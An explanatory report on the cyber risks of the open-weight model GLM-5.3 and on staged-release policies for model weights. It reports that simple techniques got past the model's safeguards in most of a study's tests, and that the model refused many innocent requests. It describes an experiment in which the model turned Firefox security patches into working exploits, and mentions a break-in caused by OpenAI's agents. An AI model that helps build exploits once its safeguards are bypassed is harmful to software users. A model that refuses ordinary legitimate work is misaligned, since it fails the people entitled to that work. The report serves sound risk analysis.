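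Attacks also become cheaper once an open model catches up. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack its simulated company network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model.

It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 ended the head start that Anthropic gave defenders in April with Claude Mythos Preview. In an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat GLM-5.3 as the same kind of model as Mythos Preview. If they are right, the head start lasted less than five months, from 7 April to 28 August. But in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a combined index of cyber tests and puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives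 January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The disagreement may come from the choice of tests, since GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models at triggering known flaws but not at building attacks.

### Downloads, refusals and altered versions

By 2 September, the full model had 94,403 downloads and Flash had 441,348. A copy of the model card from 6 September shows 410,074 downloads for the full model, close to the 429,000 that gpt-oss-120b had after its first week. We can't calculate the models' reach from these counts, because they include automated requests and nobody yet knows the eventual total.

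The full model has 753 billion weights, which take up about 377 gigabytes at 4 bits each. That is too much for a home computer's memory, but noze found three independent compressed versions in one format alone, along with copies from Unsloth that people had already downloaded 74,544 times. The August article from noze also describes a program that runs GLM-5.2 with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading parts of the model from disk as needed. The same method should work for GLM-5.3, though slowly.

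By 6 September, the hub listed 37 compressed versions of the full model and three that people had trained further. The list does not show whether any of those three had lost its safeguards. People altered the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B within two days of its release, but GLM-5.3 needs far more hardware, which may explain why there were so few further-trained versions.

A misuser may not need an altered version. On the discussion page for *GLM-5.3*, users complained that the model refused more requests than GLM-5.2 did. Yet Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models, though Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this comparison. The users' complaints are compatible with the test results, because a model can refuse many innocent requests and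 still comply with harmful ones when someone uses a standard trick. If that is true of GLM-5.3, two more weeks of safety training inconvenienced honest users more than attackers.

Under the licence, companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model. Smaller hosts and people who run the model privately need no approval.

### Six versions of Firefox

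The best evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do outside a standard test comes from Epoch AI. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's public code before users receive them, and describes the fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid attracting attention. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the code changes Mozilla had published since. They instructed the model once to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it then worked alone.

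GLM-5.3 built a working attack on all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Opening the attacker's web page in Firefox would have sent the attacker the user's private files, such as saved passwords. The model took 12 to 48 hours to build each attack, according to a Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026).

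Each attack needed more than the published fixes. The model also had to rediscover an unpublished flaw to escape the protected area where Firefox runs web pages. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

The experiment shows a problem with counting patches as protection. Once attackers have a model like this, they can use a published fix to locate the flaw. The median time between fix and release is 19 days, which gives them more than two weeks to exploit it. Each patch may therefore make an attack easier until users install the update. Epoch AI advises software makers to release fixes faster and to avoid publishing several at once that an attacker could combine.

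### The disclosures of October

In October, security researchers published so many critical flaws in widely used software that some people called it "Black October". These included flaws in GitLab, a service where companies keep their code, and a flaw known as PHP2Shell. The disclosures came about two months after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and the timing could suggest a connection.

The timing is weak evidence because people usually find and report flaws to get them fixed, so a wave of disclosures mostly reflects defenders' work. Many of those defenders had access to closed models. Project Glasswing alone reported about 21 flaws a day to maintainers between late May and early November. Anthropic counts 733 public identifiers issued for its findings by 2 November.

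Embargoes also delay the publication of flaws after they are found. If a flaw became public in October because a 90-day embargo expired, its maintainer learned of it in July, before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. If Z.ai's partners gave maintainers 90 days from mid-August, those embargoes did not expire until mid-November. Maintainers who finished their fixes early could have published sooner, so GLM models may still have found some of the flaws disclosed in October.

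Reported break-ins rose too, but nobody seems to have publicly traced one to GLM-5.3. Doing so would require evidence from an attacker's own systems, like the records that exposed the BOSSAI operator, or a recognisable sign of the model in the attack. The lack of a traced case after three months is not strong reassurance, because recorded misuse of earlier models took seven months or more to appear. The attack on Taiwan's government with eight open models was already public when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so it did not use the new weights.

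In the spring, Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, criticised fears about open models in his Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He admitted, though, that an open model as strong as Mythos was a harder case than earlier ones. In early autumn he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached that level and that little had visibly changed more than a month later. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos's weights in April.

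Lambert (2026) returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely agreed with it, but said he was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected a costly period in which the whole industry has to change how it handles software, and he gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than disaster. He also pointed out that an attack like Epoch AI's requires more than a flaw, since someone has to set up the web page and get victims to visit it.

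Lambert's argument about April does not follow from what happened after August, even if GLM-5.3 has harmed nobody. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and had patched several hundred of the flaws it found. An open release in April would have given attackers the same model before any of that work. The months after August can only show how dangerous such a model is when defenders have had a head start.

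### Defenders who need the weights

A delay also holds back defenders who can't send their data to an outside company. noze points out that until the weights came out, nobody could use GLM-5.3 on code that had to stay inside their own network. This delay lasted only two weeks, and GLM-5.2 was already available as a weaker alternative.

Hugging Face had needed such an alternative in July, when hosted models refused to help it investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents and it used GLM-5.2 instead. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, presents the incident as a reversal of the usual warning about open models, since the users of a closed model had unintentionally caused the attack.

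People disagree about how far that lesson extends. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but a critic quoted in the same article, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, called this overstated. A model that helps investigate a break-in won't necessarily help a maintainer repair software before an attack.

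Companies that host models could solve part of the problem by giving verified defenders a version that refuses fewer requests, as Z.ai and Anthropic both do. But defenders would need approval before an emergency and would still have to send sensitive evidence to another company. The case for open weights is therefore strongest where defenders need privacy or immediate access. This is a better argument against withholding weights indefinitely than against a two-week delay, especially when a slightly older open model can do the work.

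### Two policies for staged release

Two weeks before Z.ai's announcement, the American company Thinking Machines published a general policy for releasing model weights, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Under the policy, the company would assess whether the model is safe, including after someone removes its safeguards, and whether the surrounding "ecosystem" is ready, meaning that organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress. It would widen access in steps, for example from a monitored service to hosted fine-tuning, taking each step only when the evidence supports it. It also wants the steps to be quick, because defenders learn little of use from a model that rivals have already overtaken.

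Thinking Machines had just released its own Inkling models without a long staged process. Four outside organisations tested the models before release, and the company concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. The company has therefore not yet had to apply its policy to a model like GLM-5.3, which was well ahead of other open models at building attacks.

In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a more detailed scheme. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. A green model can go straight to open release, but only if the risk remains acceptable after someone has altered it. A yellow model needs restricted or staged release, and the developer suspends or postpones the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, the framework can only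 recommend measures by hosting sites and others, because nobody can reverse the release.

The zone depends on the model's abilities, who could use it, the settings in which they would run it, and how well society could withstand the harm, so the same model could be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next. Tse and colleagues also set a stricter standard for open models than for closed ones, because a single skilled team can remove an open model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

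The framework's eight contributors, three of whom work for Z.ai, cite GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing the right release channel, with vetted partners first, wider hosted access next and the weights last. This is therefore the company's account of its own decision. By this account, Z.ai published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and preparations for release. Those conditions concern the developer's own work, so Z.ai could meet them while almost all the flaws in its ledger were still under embargo.

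Both policies treat society's readiness as a reason to release or wait, but neither says how many systems defenders must have protected first. Commey's proposal to tie release to milestones of that kind would make the delay much longer. At k = 2.5, maintainers would need about 101 days to patch half of the flaws and 11 months to patch 90%. If patching took 30 days on average, those times would fall to 21 and 69 days. A developer could plausibly wait 69 days, but 11 months is longer than the lag AISI measured between closed and open models, so another company would probably have published similar weights by then.
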